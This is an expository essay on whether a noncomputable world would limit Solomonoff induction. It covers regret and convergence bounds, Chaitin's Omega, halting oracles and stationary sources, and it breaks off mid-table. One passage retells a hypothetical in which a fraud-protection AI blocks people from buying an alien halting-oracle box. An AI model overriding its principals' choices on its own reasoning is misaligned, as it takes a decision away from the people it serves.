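# Whether a Noncomputable World Would Limit Solomonoff Induction

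## The ideal predictor, and what it means for a world to be noncomputable

Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a theoretical method for predicting how a series of observations will continue. It starts from every forecasting rule that a computer program can express, gives each rule a weight (usually a larger one for a shorter program) and predicts with the weighted average of their forecasts. As data arrive, weight shifts towards the rules that predicted them well. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so researchers treat it as an ideal. They disagree about how much that ideal achieves. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that it arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no truly universal prediction method can exist.

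One worry is that the average may leave out the world's true law. It includes only rules that a program can follow or at least approximate, and nothing in logic guarantees that the world runs on such rules. How much the omission would hurt prediction depends on what the predictor has to do, how its predictions are scored, and in what sense the world is noncomputable.

### Predicting one symbol at a time

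A sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time, and before each symbol the predictor assigns a probability to 0 and to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems, such as classifying objects or predicting whether the next raven will be black, become the same task once the past observations form a single sequence to continue. A computable forecaster is a program that, given any past data, outputs a probability for each possible next symbol.

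Predictions are scored by log loss, which for each symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The loss is infinite if the predictor was fully confident in a different symbol. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the total loss depends only on the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string. A predictor's regret relative to another is its total loss minus the other's on the same data.

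One simple predictor always gives 1/2 to each symbol, as if watching a fair coin. A second gives a 1 a probability equal to the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of symbols so far plus two. A third averages the two, starting from equal weights. On the data 1, 1, 1, they perform as follows.

| Predictor | First 1 | Second 1 | Third 1 | Whole string | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
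| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Counter | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Equal mixture | 1/2 | 7/12 | 9/14 | 3/16 | 2.42 bits |

The coin forecaster's regret against the counter is one bit. After two 1s, the mixture's weights have changed from 1/2 each to 3/7 for the coin and 4/7 for the counter, because the counter gave those two symbols a higher probability. If the third symbol had been 0, the counter would have done worst, with 3.58 bits against the coin's 3, and the mixture would again have been between them, at 3.26.

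### The universal predictor

Solomonoff's idea is to do this with all forecasters at once. The obvious version is a mixture of every computable forecaster, but no program can list exactly those forecasters. Some programs predict for a while and then compute for ever without giving the next probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can filter these programs out, so the standard construction includes them.

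A program that may stop producing output leaves some probability unassigned. A probability assignment that allows this loss is called a semimeasure. It gives the empty string at most 1, and it gives each string x at least as much as it gives x0 and x1 together, whereas an ordinary probability assignment requires equality. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the empty string gets 1, the strings 0 and 1 get 1/4 each, and every string after that splits its probability evenly between its two continuations. Half of the probability is lost at the first step and none after that. Some writers interpret the lost probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that interpretation, and Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for obtaining a class of forecasters that contains a universal member.

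The universal predictor, M for short, is a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures:

M(x) = Σ w(P) · P(x),

where the sum runs over the semimeasures P and every weight w(P) is positive. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the value from below without ever showing how close it has come. An equivalent description makes the reason visible. Feed a universal computer, one that can run any program, with coin tosses in place of a program. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, put the procedure, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2 to the power of minus the program's length whenever one of them has printed x. A 20-bit program adds about one part in a million. The running total climbs towards M(x), but a short program that has printed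 nothing for a century may still print x tomorrow.

The most important property of M is dominance, which means that M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any forecaster in the mixture gives it. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) defines M as any lower semicomputable semimeasure with this property.

Dominance also shows why M is not computable. Suppose a program could calculate M exactly. A second program could then use it to write a sequence, choosing 0 wherever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 everywhere else. M gives each symbol of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first t symbols together at most 1/2 to the power t, which shrinks towards zero. But because a program wrote the sequence, some forecaster in the mixture predicts all of it with certainty, and M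 must give the sequence at least that forecaster's fixed weight, however long the sequence gets. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate M exactly. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used a version of it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The same argument shows that for any computable forecaster, there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

M's prediction for the next symbol is its value for the extended string divided by its value for the string so far. Because of the leak, the predictions for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Normalised M rescales them at each step so that they add up to one. If they are 0.5 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 0, the normalised predictions are 0.625 and 0.375. Leike and Hutter point out that rescaling never lowers the probability of a string, so normalised M keeps the dominance property.

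The usual weights depend on program length. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x, where "self-delimiting" means that the program's own bits determine where it ends. A string of a million 0s has a small K because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. K(P) is the same measure applied to a forecaster P. A standard result that Bauwens and Kuznetsov rely on says that, up to a constant factor, M gives each string at least 2 to the power of minus K(P) times the probability P gives it. For a forecaster that takes 100 bits to write down, that multiplier is roughly 2 to the power of minus 100, however long the string.

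### Halting, oracles and Ω

The standard example of a noncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. *From Philosophy to Program Size* describes a program that searches for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stops only if it finds some. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem implies that this program runs for ever. Proofs can settle special cases like this one, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program answers the question correctly in every case. If one did, somebody could write a program that applies it to its own text and then does the opposite of the answer. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, stresses that if a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will find out, whereas no general method establishes that a program will never halt.

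A halting oracle is a device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. Centuries before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it could have determined that a program that stops only when it finds a counterexample to the theorem would run forever.

Some noncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can approximate it with guesses that eventually settle, with no signal that they have settled. The answer to a single halting question is an example. The guess starts as "never halts" and changes to "halts" if the program stops when run. It changes at most once and ends up right, but someone who sees "never halts" after ten years cannot know whether it is final. Leike and Hutter show that predictions by M and by normalised M are limit-computable too. Each prediction is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates only increase,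 so the estimated ratio can rise or fall before it settles.

Chaitin's number, Ω, is the probability that a program halts if coin tosses supply its bits, and it encodes the answers to all halting questions. In a toy language whose only halting programs are 0 and 101, Ω is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. A real programming language has infinitely many halting programs, and the value of Ω depends on the language. Someone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could work out which programs of up to N bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel and add each program's probability to a total when it halts, until the total reaches the number given by those N digits. Any program of at most N bits that is still running will never halt, because adding its probability would push the total above Ω.

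That is also why the digits of Ω are incompressible. Chaitin states that calculating N bits of Ω takes an N-bit program (in the exact theorem, up to a constant). Still, *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* gives the first 64 exact bits of Ω for one particular machine. Ω is also limit-computable, since the total from running every program in parallel rises towards it and each digit eventually stops changing.

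### Three ways for a world to be noncomputable

The Church-Turing thesis does not prove that the world is computable, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that the thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rote with paper and pencil, and that what a machine can do may be different. Robin Gandy observed in 1980 that some imaginary machines that obey Newtonian mechanics and use messengers of unlimited speed could compute things that no program can. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three theses about physics, the strongest of which holds that every physical aspect of every real system is computable, and reports that nobody knows which of the three, if any, is correct. *Physical Uncomputability* (Copeland, 2017) also treats the computability of the physical world as an open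 question.

There is little evidence either way. The same encyclopedia's *Computation in Physical Systems* finds little positive support for the idea that the universe is a computer. On the other hand, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that physics that can't be simulated would need processes that can do something like solve the halting problem, and that no proposed device of this sort has proved physically realizable. The paper attributes this to the Church-Turing thesis, which seems a mistake if the thesis is only about rote calculation. The lack of any working device is a better reason to doubt that such physics exists.

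A world could be noncomputable in its observations, as it would be if a star blinked out the digits of Ω, one each night. No program prints that sequence, but every digit has a definite value that a strong enough predictor could give in advance. An ordinary fair coin tossed forever also produces a noncomputable sequence with probability one, because there are only countably many programs and therefore only countably many computable sequences. The coin's law, that heads has probability one half on every toss, is about as simple as a law can be, and no predictor could improve on it without inside information about the tosses.

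The noncomputable part could instead be the probabilities. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability Ω, independently on each toss. The observations are random, and no program can calculate the probability that governs them. A computable forecaster can approximate this probability but never state it exactly.

Finally, the world could contain a device that answers noncomputable questions. An observer's data would then depend on what people ask it. If they ask only about programs whose behaviour they already understand, an ordinary program could have produced the same answers, so the data would not reveal the noncomputable physics. The cases can also overlap. For example, an observer who had copied down N digits from the star could use them as a halting oracle for all programs of up to N bits.

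### The aliens' black box

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, a post to a mailing list, imagined that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and announces that some of the fundamental laws of physics are not computable. The aliens say they can build black boxes that work as halting oracles, at one query per hour. They give away one sample and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, on the condition that nobody opens a box to see how it works.

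Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. At one query an hour, a year of testing yields 8,760 answers. The testers can in principle confirm a "halts" answer by running the program, but for a "never halts" answer they can usually observe only that the program hasn't halted yet. Many people are ready to buy. But an artificial intelligence built to protect Earth from interstellar fraud blocks the sale. It reasons from a universal distribution, like M, over computable possibilities. It concludes that halting oracles have probability zero, so the sample must have given all those correct answers by chance.

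Dai concluded that this formalism fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by induction, since people would stop denying the box's powers given enough evidence. One can dispute whether using M commits someone to the AI's verdict, and either way a buyer might care more about how well M predicts the box's next answer than about what the box is.

Nature need not be bound by the limits on programs. In a world with a blinking star or a genuine box, a predictor that could answer halting questions could foresee things that M would miss, because M mixes only what programs can compute or approximate from below. But any rival that people could write down and run as a program is a computable forecaster, and on any data from any world, M's total loss exceeds that of a given computable forecaster by at most a constant.

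## The guarantee against every computable forecaster

The constant limit on M's extra loss against a given computable forecaster has a proof three lines long. Let ν be the forecaster and w its weight in the mixture. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is w · ν(x). So for every string x:

M(x) ≥ w · ν(x)

−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + log(1/w)

(total loss of M on x) − (total loss of ν on x) ≤ log(1/w)

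The second line takes minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides, which reverses the inequality. The third line holds because a predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole string. The bound also holds for normalised M, because rescaling preserves dominance.

The proof does not depend on where x came from or average over the strings that might have occurred. The bound therefore holds for a weather record, a run of coin tosses, the digits of Ω or the answers of a halting oracle. Sterkenburg proves it for mixtures over any countable pool of forecasters, so computability matters only because it determines which forecasters are in the pool.

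The way ν's weight changes also shows why its starting weight sets the limit. Whenever M gives the actual symbol half the probability that ν gave it, ν's weight in the mixture doubles. M's regret against ν equals the number of times that weight has doubled since the start, counting fractions of a doubling. A weight that starts at 1/8 can double only three times before it reaches 1, when ν makes up the whole mixture. In the earlier mixture of a fair-coin forecaster and a counter, three 1s raised the counter's weight from 1/2 to 2/3, which is 0.42 of a doubling, so the mixture's loss was 0.42 bits more than the counter's.

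### A 100-bit forecaster over a million symbols

A forecaster that needs a 100-bit program has a weight of about 2 to the power of minus 100. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to each symbol that occurs over a million symbols, its total loss is about 152,003 bits, so M's is at most about 152,103 bits. A fair-coin forecaster would lose 1,000,000 bits. M's disadvantage against the 100-bit forecaster averages at most 0.0001 bits per symbol, and over ten million symbols it would average at most a tenth of that.

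The bound doesn't fix when M falls behind. M might give half the forecaster's probability to the actual symbol on 100 occasions, or lose as much in one large mistake. *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats the constant as a fixed limit on errors. One character supposes that an infant brain amounts to a program of 75 megabytes, which is 600 million bits. Each time M gives the next pixel half the probability that the infant gives it, M permanently uses up one of those bits. "Permanently" is slightly too strong, because M can regain bits by predicting better than the infant for a while, and then lose them again. The 600 million bits are few compared with the data M receives, since the raw video feed in the dialogue delivers that many in under a sixth of a second.

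These lengths depend on the programming language. A forecaster that takes 100 bits in one language might take 5,000 in another, although the difference can't exceed the length of a program that translates between them (up to a small constant). In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff regards this dependence as useful. Researchers can give short codes to the concepts they expect to need, which builds what they already know into the reference machine and reduces the predictor's errors.

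The guarantee is weak against forecasters with very long programs. For any record of a million coin tosses, there is a forecaster that has the whole record written into it and predicts every toss with certainty, so its loss is zero. But its program is usually about a million bits long, so the bound allows M to lose a million bits, as much as the fair-coin forecaster loses. M therefore stays close to forecasters whose programs are short compared with the data, but not within a fixed distance of whichever forecaster looks best afterwards. Some of these short programs change their method partway. A program that follows one rule up to symbol 400,000 and another from then on is roughly as long as the two rules together, plus a few dozen bits for the switching point.

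### What a computable world adds

M could match every computable forecaster and still give poor probabilities, if the forecasters were all poor. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, from 1978, rules this out, but it needs an assumption about the data. Suppose that a computable law μ gives each possible next symbol a probability and that the world draws its symbols accordingly. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for a 0 and the true probability, and square it. Add up these squares over all steps, and average the total over the sequences that μ could produce. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, gives the bound on the result:

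total expected squared error ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

For a law with a 100-bit description, the main term is about 35, however long the sequence is. Ignoring the added constant, M can therefore miss the true probability by more than 0.1 only about 3,500 times on average (35 divided by 0.1 squared). Hutter points out that the theorem does not determine when those misses occur. They could come late, if the world changes. Solomonoff imagines a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and is then given questions about linguistics. A law that covers both subjects has a longer description, so the theorem allows more errors after the switch.

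The proof starts from the same dominance property as the regret bound. It is simplest for normalised M, with losses in natural logarithms. No predictor has a lower expected loss than μ on data drawn from μ. If a predictor's probability differs from μ's by d at some step, its expected extra loss at that step is at least 2d². Dominance limits M's total expected extra loss to ln(1/w), where w is now the weight of μ. The squared differences therefore sum to at most half of ln(1/w) in expectation, which is about 35 when w is 2 to the power of minus 100.

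This argument requires the true law μ to be in the mixture, because otherwise μ has no weight w to put into the formula. Hutter calls this assumption essential and remarks that it becomes less restrictive as the class of laws grows. But M's class includes noncomputable laws only if they are semimeasures whose probabilities sum to less than one. If the world follows a noncomputable law whose probabilities sum to one, the theorem in this form gives no bound.

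Solomonoff also gives a more general version, which shows what one would need instead. Let a(n) be a fraction such that M gives every string of n symbols at least a(n) times the probability that the true law gives it. The total expected squared error over the first n symbols is then at most half of ln(1/a(n)). If a(n) stays above some positive number, the total is finite, as before. If a(n) falls like 1/n, the total over a million symbols is at most about 7, which is still very good. If a(n) halves with every symbol, the bound rises by about 0.35 per symbol, which makes it useless, since a predictor that always answers one half never has a squared error above 0.25 on any symbol.

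| | Regret bound | Convergence theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the data | None | A computable law generates them |
| What M is compared with | Any given computable forecaster | The true probabilities |
| Where it holds | On every string | On average over the law's possible strings |
| Size for a 100-bit forecaster or law | About 100 bits of log loss | About 35 in total squared error |

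### Restricting nature or restricting the forecasters

Sterkenburg separates two senses in which a predictor might be called universal. A predictor is universally reliable if its probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, whichever computable law generates the data. M has this property, by the convergence theorem. Sterkenburg objects that reliability still rests on a very general inductive assumption. Anyone who considers it truly universal must hold that people can only ever encounter data generated by a computable process, which is a hard claim to evaluate. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, so far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

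Schervish's remark also suggests that, if statisticians do face those restrictions, we can make the assumption about them instead of about nature. Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally optimal if it is in some sense as good as any prediction method that people could actually run. The regret bound makes this precise for log loss. Identifying the methods people could run with the computable ones requires only the original Church-Turing thesis, which is about what people can calculate by rote.

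Sterkenburg compares this move with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, since the world might produce a sequence on which it fails. But he thought one might prove that induction succeeds if any method does. His candidate was the "straight rule", which estimates the long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. If 60 of the first 100 symbols are 1s, the estimated long-run share of 1s is 60%. These estimates approach the long-run frequency whenever it exists, which is the only case in which any method could find it.

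Sterkenburg finds Reichenbach's version ultimately unconvincing. One weakness is that many other rules also approach the long-run frequency, including rules that give absurd answers for the first billion symbols. M's guarantee is stronger in this respect because it puts a numerical bound on regret at every finite length. A method that gave absurd answers for a billion symbols would have enormous regret against some very short programs, which M's bound rules out.

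Sterkenburg notes that the guarantee also does not ensure that M's predictions converge to the correct symbols on every individual sequence where some forecaster's predictions do. The regret bound limits only how far M's total loss can exceed the forecaster's. If the forecaster's loss per symbol shrinks towards zero but still adds up to infinity, the bound allows M to gain a few bits on the forecaster over a long stretch, lose them in one bad prediction, and repeat this pattern for ever.

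Sterkenburg reports that, for any two versions of M built from different programming languages, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge. In a computable world these sequences have probability zero, because both versions converge to the true law. A noncomputable world could always produce such a sequence. The two versions' total losses would still stay within a constant of each other, but their probabilities for the next symbol could keep differing.

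M is not computable, so it is not one of the usable methods that it matches. Sterkenburg counts this against calling M optimal.

### The argument that noncomputable physics is harmless

If the aim is only to keep up with other forecasters, it may not matter whether physics is computable. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines in a 2009 mailing-list discussion with Wei Dai and Abram Demski. Demski had objected that Solomonoff's method assumes a computable universe, though a noncomputable one is conceivable. Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, agreed with Demski. Yudkowsky replied that the method is meant to do better than any computable probability distribution someone could put over the universe, not to assume that the universe itself is computable. If a physicist who believes in halting oracles reaches forecasts by a computable process of thought, those forecasts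 are already in the mixture, whatever they are about.

Dai conceded part of this. A computable human could come to believe in noncomputable physics, but the belief would not by itself help them beat M in a prediction game.

Dai then tried to construct data that M would predict badly. He imagined a being that has a computer powerful enough to calculate M and always produces the symbol to which M assigns the lower probability. M is then wrong every time, so a forecaster that always predicts 0 would beat it on the count of wrong guesses by a margin that grows without limit. Yudkowsky answered that the guarantee concerns accumulated log scores. He compared the set-up to choosing between two doors when a tiger is always behind the one the method picks, and he expected M's probabilities to approach one half.

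The regret bound shows that Yudkowsky was right about this. Suppose the fair-coin forecaster takes 10 bits to describe. Each time M gives the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 − d, it loses at least 2.88 × d bits more than the coin forecaster. Since its total extra loss is at most 10 bits, the values of d add up to less than 3.5, however long the being continues. M guesses wrong every time, but it soon gives its guesses probabilities barely above 1/2.

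A contributor to the forum LessWrong made a related proposal in September 2010, in *Open Thread September, Part 3*. The contributor worried that someone who uses Solomonoff induction might be unable to accept that a black box solves the halting problem, even when believing this would be useful. They suggested putting weights on computable strategies for reaching a goal instead of on models of the universe. A strategy that fails loses a constant fraction of its weight, and the user follows the strategy that currently has the most weight. The user then doesn't have to decide whether halting oracles exist, because the strategy of trusting the box keeps its weight as long as it works.

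When the goal is to predict the next symbol, this is nearly the same as Solomonoff induction with random noise added to every model. For example, halving a strategy's weight after each wrong guess has the same effect as treating the strategy as a model whose guesses are each wrong with probability 1/3. The interpretation differs because the weights now measure how well a strategy has done, and a large weight does not commit anyone to a claim about physics.

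The regret bound depends on averaging over all the strategies, as M does, but the proposal follows only the heaviest one. If the only strategies are "always 0" and "always 1", an environment can make the current leader wrong at every step, even though one of the two is right at least half the time. Rathmanner and Hutter class following the leader as a simple form of prediction with expert advice, which bases its predictions on how well a set of forecasters has performed. They treat a Bayesian mixture such as M separately, but say that it resembles a variant that usually follows the leader and sometimes switches to another forecaster.

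### What the argument assumes

The harmlessness argument holds only if human reasoners are computable. If brains use noncomputable physics, a person's forecasts may not be in the mixture, in which case the bound does not apply to them. Dai pointed out that even if brains are computable, people might augment themselves with noncomputable devices and begin to think "uncomputable thoughts". A person with a halting oracle might then beat M. This objection matters most in the world under discussion, because if physics allows halting oracles, somebody might build one.

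The bound compares two predictors on the same string, so M must also receive all the data its rival receives. A person who consults a halting oracle in private has information that M lacks. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the predictor must likewise be given all the sensory data that a person has had, down to the repeated blue pixels of the sky. If the oracle's answers are part of the data, a computable person who uses them cleverly gains at most a constant number of bits on M.

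Success has to mean low log loss on observed data. It can't mean having the right theory of physics, making few wrong guesses or winning bets.

Finally, the rival has to produce its probabilities as numbers before the symbols appear, a requirement Dai also questioned. A person could believe that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and reason about this probability without being able to work it out. BB is the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a program can compute. Dai concluded that if such beliefs count, M is no longer guaranteed to be the best predictor.

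Dai's example does not show this by itself under log loss. BB(100) is a fixed whole number, so some program prints it, and the mixture includes a forecaster that uses it. A forecaster that gives 0 a probability of 1/BB(t) at every step t is not computable, but its total loss is lower than M's by at most a constant. A computable forecaster that gives 0 a probability of 1/(t + 1)² loses only one bit in total if the symbols are all 1s. If a 0 appears, except perhaps in the first few steps, it loses far less on that symbol than the busy-beaver forecaster.

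A different belief makes Dai's point better. Anyone can write down the forecast "the next symbol is certain to be the next digit of Ω". If a star is blinking out those digits, this forecast's loss stays at zero while M's keeps growing. But the person who wrote it can't say whether the next symbol will be 0 or 1. It seems reasonable to exclude such forecasts from a prediction contest, and the harmlessness argument has to exclude them. Dai would reply that people can sometimes prove that one choice is better than another without calculating the probabilities, so such a belief might still be useful for making decisions.

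### When every computable forecaster does badly

Even when all these conditions hold, M's performance is guaranteed only relative to that of its experts. Rathmanner and Hutter write that some expert performs well in any given environment, because M's experts include all computable environments. That is true if the environment is computable, but in a noncomputable one there may be no good expert to compare M with.

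On a noncomputable sequence, the total loss of every computable forecaster grows without limit. Suppose a computable forecaster's total loss stayed finite. Its loss per symbol would then shrink towards zero, so from some point on it would give every actual symbol a probability well above one half. A program could store the symbols before that point in a list and then generate the rest by always outputting the symbol with the highest forecast probability, so the sequence would be computable.

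The loss can grow very slowly, though. Consider a sequence that is 0 everywhere except at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which hold the successive digits of Ω. Only 19 of those positions fall within the first million symbols. A short program that gives even odds at those positions and predicts 0 everywhere else loses 19 bits, and M loses at most a constant more. If Ω's digits fill every position, a program that always gives even odds loses a million bits over the same length, and the regret bound guarantees only that M will not do much worse than that.

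That program would also incur a loss of a million bits on a fair coin, but a halting oracle could have supplied the digits of Ω in advance. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's dialogue called halting oracles a blind spot of Solomonoff induction, while granting that every computable method is equally unable to predict their output. Demski made the related point in 2009 that, since some noncomputable distributions dominate M, the aim of beating every computable rival does not single M out as the best ideal. Dai saw no reason to stop looking for a better ideal.

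## Noncomputable worlds the predictor still learns

A world with a noncomputable law can still be easy to predict. A star that blinks a new digit of Ω every night adds noncomputable information to the data as fast as possible, but in many other noncomputable worlds that information reaches the data so slowly, or constrains the data so tightly, that M loses only a few dozen bits over a million symbols.

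### A coin with a noncomputable bias

The coin that lands 1 with probability Ω is one such world. Its law μ is not in M's mixture, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gets around this by putting a computable forecaster ν between the two. For every string x:

log(μ(x)/M(x)) = log(μ(x)/ν(x)) + log(ν(x)/M(x))

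The left side is M's extra loss compared with the true law. The first term on the right is ν's extra loss compared with the true law, and the regret bound limits the second to K(ν) plus a constant. Averaging over the strings that the coin could produce gives:

expected extra loss of M ≤ expected extra loss of ν + K(ν) + a constant

No step requires a program to calculate μ. All M needs is some computable forecaster that learns the bias from the tosses.

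The counter introduced earlier, which uses Laplace's rule of adding one to each symbol's count before calculating its share, is such a forecaster. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, prove that it gives every string of n tosses at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that the coin's law gives it. The counter assigns probability 1/(n + 1) to each possible number of 1s, from 0 to n, and divides it equally among the strings with that many 1s. The coin's law also gives those strings equal probabilities, but their total probability under that law is at most 1. The counter's extra loss is therefore at most the base-2 logarithm of n + 1, or about 20 bits after a million tosses.

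The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator roughly halves this extra loss by adding one half, instead of one, to each count. After 01010, the counter gives another 0 a probability of 4/7, and the estimator gives it 7/12. Boris Ryabko's *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) presents Krichevsky's result that the estimator's expected extra loss is at most half of log2 n plus a constant. For a two-sided coin the constant is at most 1, so the expected extra loss after a million tosses is at most about 11 bits.

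M's expected extra loss is therefore at most 11 bits plus the length of a program for the estimator, or 111 bits if that program takes 100. The inequality behind the convergence theorem then implies that the expected sum of squared differences between M's probabilities and the true bias is at most about 38, which is a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.006 per toss.

A coin's noncomputable bias adds little prediction error because the later digits of the bias hardly affect the data. After n tosses, the observed frequency of 1s is typically within about 1/√n of the bias, so each further binary digit takes four times as many tosses to learn. A million tosses reveal about ten binary digits, and whether a program could compute the rest makes no difference to those tosses.

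If the coin's bias is computable, M's total extra loss is at most a constant, however long the tossing goes on. This advantage can take a very long time to appear. If the shortest program for the bias has 1,000 bits, the bound from the 100-bit estimator is tighter than the constant bound until about 2 to the power of 1,800 tosses.

Other predictors are subject to the logarithmic growth too. Krichevsky also proved that for any predictor, computable or not, there is a coin on which the expected extra loss is at least ½ log2 n minus a constant. This limit applies even to a predictor with a halting oracle, because it would still have to learn the coin's bias from tosses.

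For almost all coins, M's probability for the next toss converges to the true bias, rather than only being close to it on average. The estimator is itself a computable law, since it gives the same probabilities as choosing a bias at random from a certain distribution and then tossing that coin. Solomonoff's theorem applies to this law, so M's probabilities converge to the estimator's, and the estimator's converge to the bias. The exceptional biases have total probability zero, but this argument doesn't settle whether a particular bias, such as Ω, is among them.

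However, no predictor can forecast the distant future correctly for every coin, as Daniil Ryabko (2010) explains in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*. Under the true law, the long-run share of 1s equals the coin's bias with probability one. But a predictor can give positive probability to at most countably many exact values of that share, and there are uncountably many coins. For nearly all of them, M can be almost right about every next toss while giving the true long-run share zero probability.

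### Sources whose statistics stay the same

A coin is the simplest stationary source, a random process in which any pattern has the same probability at every position. Weather is stationary if, say, the chance of rain depends only on whether it rained the day before. This law has two biases, one for days after rain and one for days after dry weather, and both could be noncomputable. A forecaster that keeps a separate Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator for each kind of day has an extra loss of about 20 bits over a million days, twice the extra loss for one coin.

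The same method works for a source whose next symbol depends on the previous k symbols. The forecaster keeps a separate estimator for each of the 2^k possible contexts. For example, in the string 00101100111010, the context 00 has occurred twice and was followed by a 1 both times, so a forecaster with a memory of two symbols assigns probability 5/6 to a 1 after the next 00. Over n symbols, the main term of the extra loss is half of log2 n bits for each context. With a memory of ten symbols, this comes to about 10,200 bits over a million symbols, or 0.01 bits per symbol.

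A forecaster usually doesn't know how long the source's memory is. In 1988 Boris Ryabko addressed this by averaging over forecasters of every memory length, with a weight of about 0.37 for no memory, 0.13 for a memory of one symbol, 0.07 for two, and so on. A program can calculate this infinite average because all forecasters with a memory of n or more symbols give a string of n symbols the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

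Ryabko's predictor works for every stationary source that is ergodic, meaning roughly that the frequencies in a single long run match the source's probabilities. With probability one, its loss per symbol approaches the entropy rate, which is the long-run loss per symbol of the true law. This holds even if the source has unlimited memory, because forecasters with longer memories get closer and closer to it, and for any fixed memory length, the extra loss from learning the contexts becomes negligible per symbol.

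The theorem does not require the source's law to be computable. Since Ryabko's predictor is a short program, M's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant, so M's loss per symbol also approaches the entropy rate. M therefore learns every stationary ergodic source on average, including uncountably many whose laws no program can calculate.

Ordinary data compression can do the same job as Ryabko's predictor. Any method that compresses every stationary ergodic source down to its entropy rate defines a forecaster that gives higher probabilities to strings with shorter codes. *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points* (2020) proves that such a forecaster also predicts well under a mild condition. The probabilities used by the text-compression method PPM satisfy this condition.

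This guarantee holds only on average over the steps. Ryabko proved that for every predictor, including M, there is a stationary ergodic source on which the expected extra loss for the next symbol returns to nearly half a bit infinitely often. For M, the source's law must be noncomputable, because on data from a computable law M's extra loss per step goes to zero with probability one. So a noncomputable law can cause M to make sizeable errors forever, though on a shrinking share of the steps.

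Ryabko and Hutter found the same division when a(n), the guaranteed fraction in Solomonoff's more general bound, shrinks towards zero. If a(n) shrinks more slowly than exponentially, the expected error, averaged over steps, goes to zero. But however slowly a(n) shrinks to zero, in some cases the predictor's probabilities fail to converge step by step.

There is also no general limit on how long M takes to learn a stationary source. A source that repeats a record of a million fair coin tosses for ever, starting at a random point, is stationary and easy to predict after the first cycle. During the first cycle, though, any predictor's loss averages at least a million bits over all possible records, so its loss on at least one record must be at least that large. A longer record would delay learning further. The bound for sources with a memory of k symbols gives a rate only because it limits the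 memory.

The data M learns from must also come from a stationary source. Daniil Ryabko proves that if stationary laws are instead treated as rival forecasters and the data can come from anywhere, no predictor can match all of them, even on average. M is guaranteed to keep up with every computable forecaster on any data, but no predictor has such a guarantee for this larger class of rivals.

### A halting oracle's answers to a fixed list

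The aliens' black box is not random. Scientists testing it could write a program that lists their questions in advance, such as whether each program halts, taking the programs in order of length. They would record 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". There are 2^n possible strings of n answers, but n and the number of those n programs that halt are enough to identify the right one. Given these two numbers, a program can recover the answers by running all n programs in parallel until that many have halted, because the rest never will.

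For example, suppose the list has five programs, and only the second and fourth halt, after 3 and 4,000 steps respectively. The correct answers are then 01010. A program that follows this procedure would produce the following results, depending on the count it starts with.

| Assumed number that halt | Answers printed | When |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000 | At once |
| 1 | 01000 | After 3 steps |
| 2 | 01010 | After 4,000 steps |
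| 3, 4 or 5 | None | Never |

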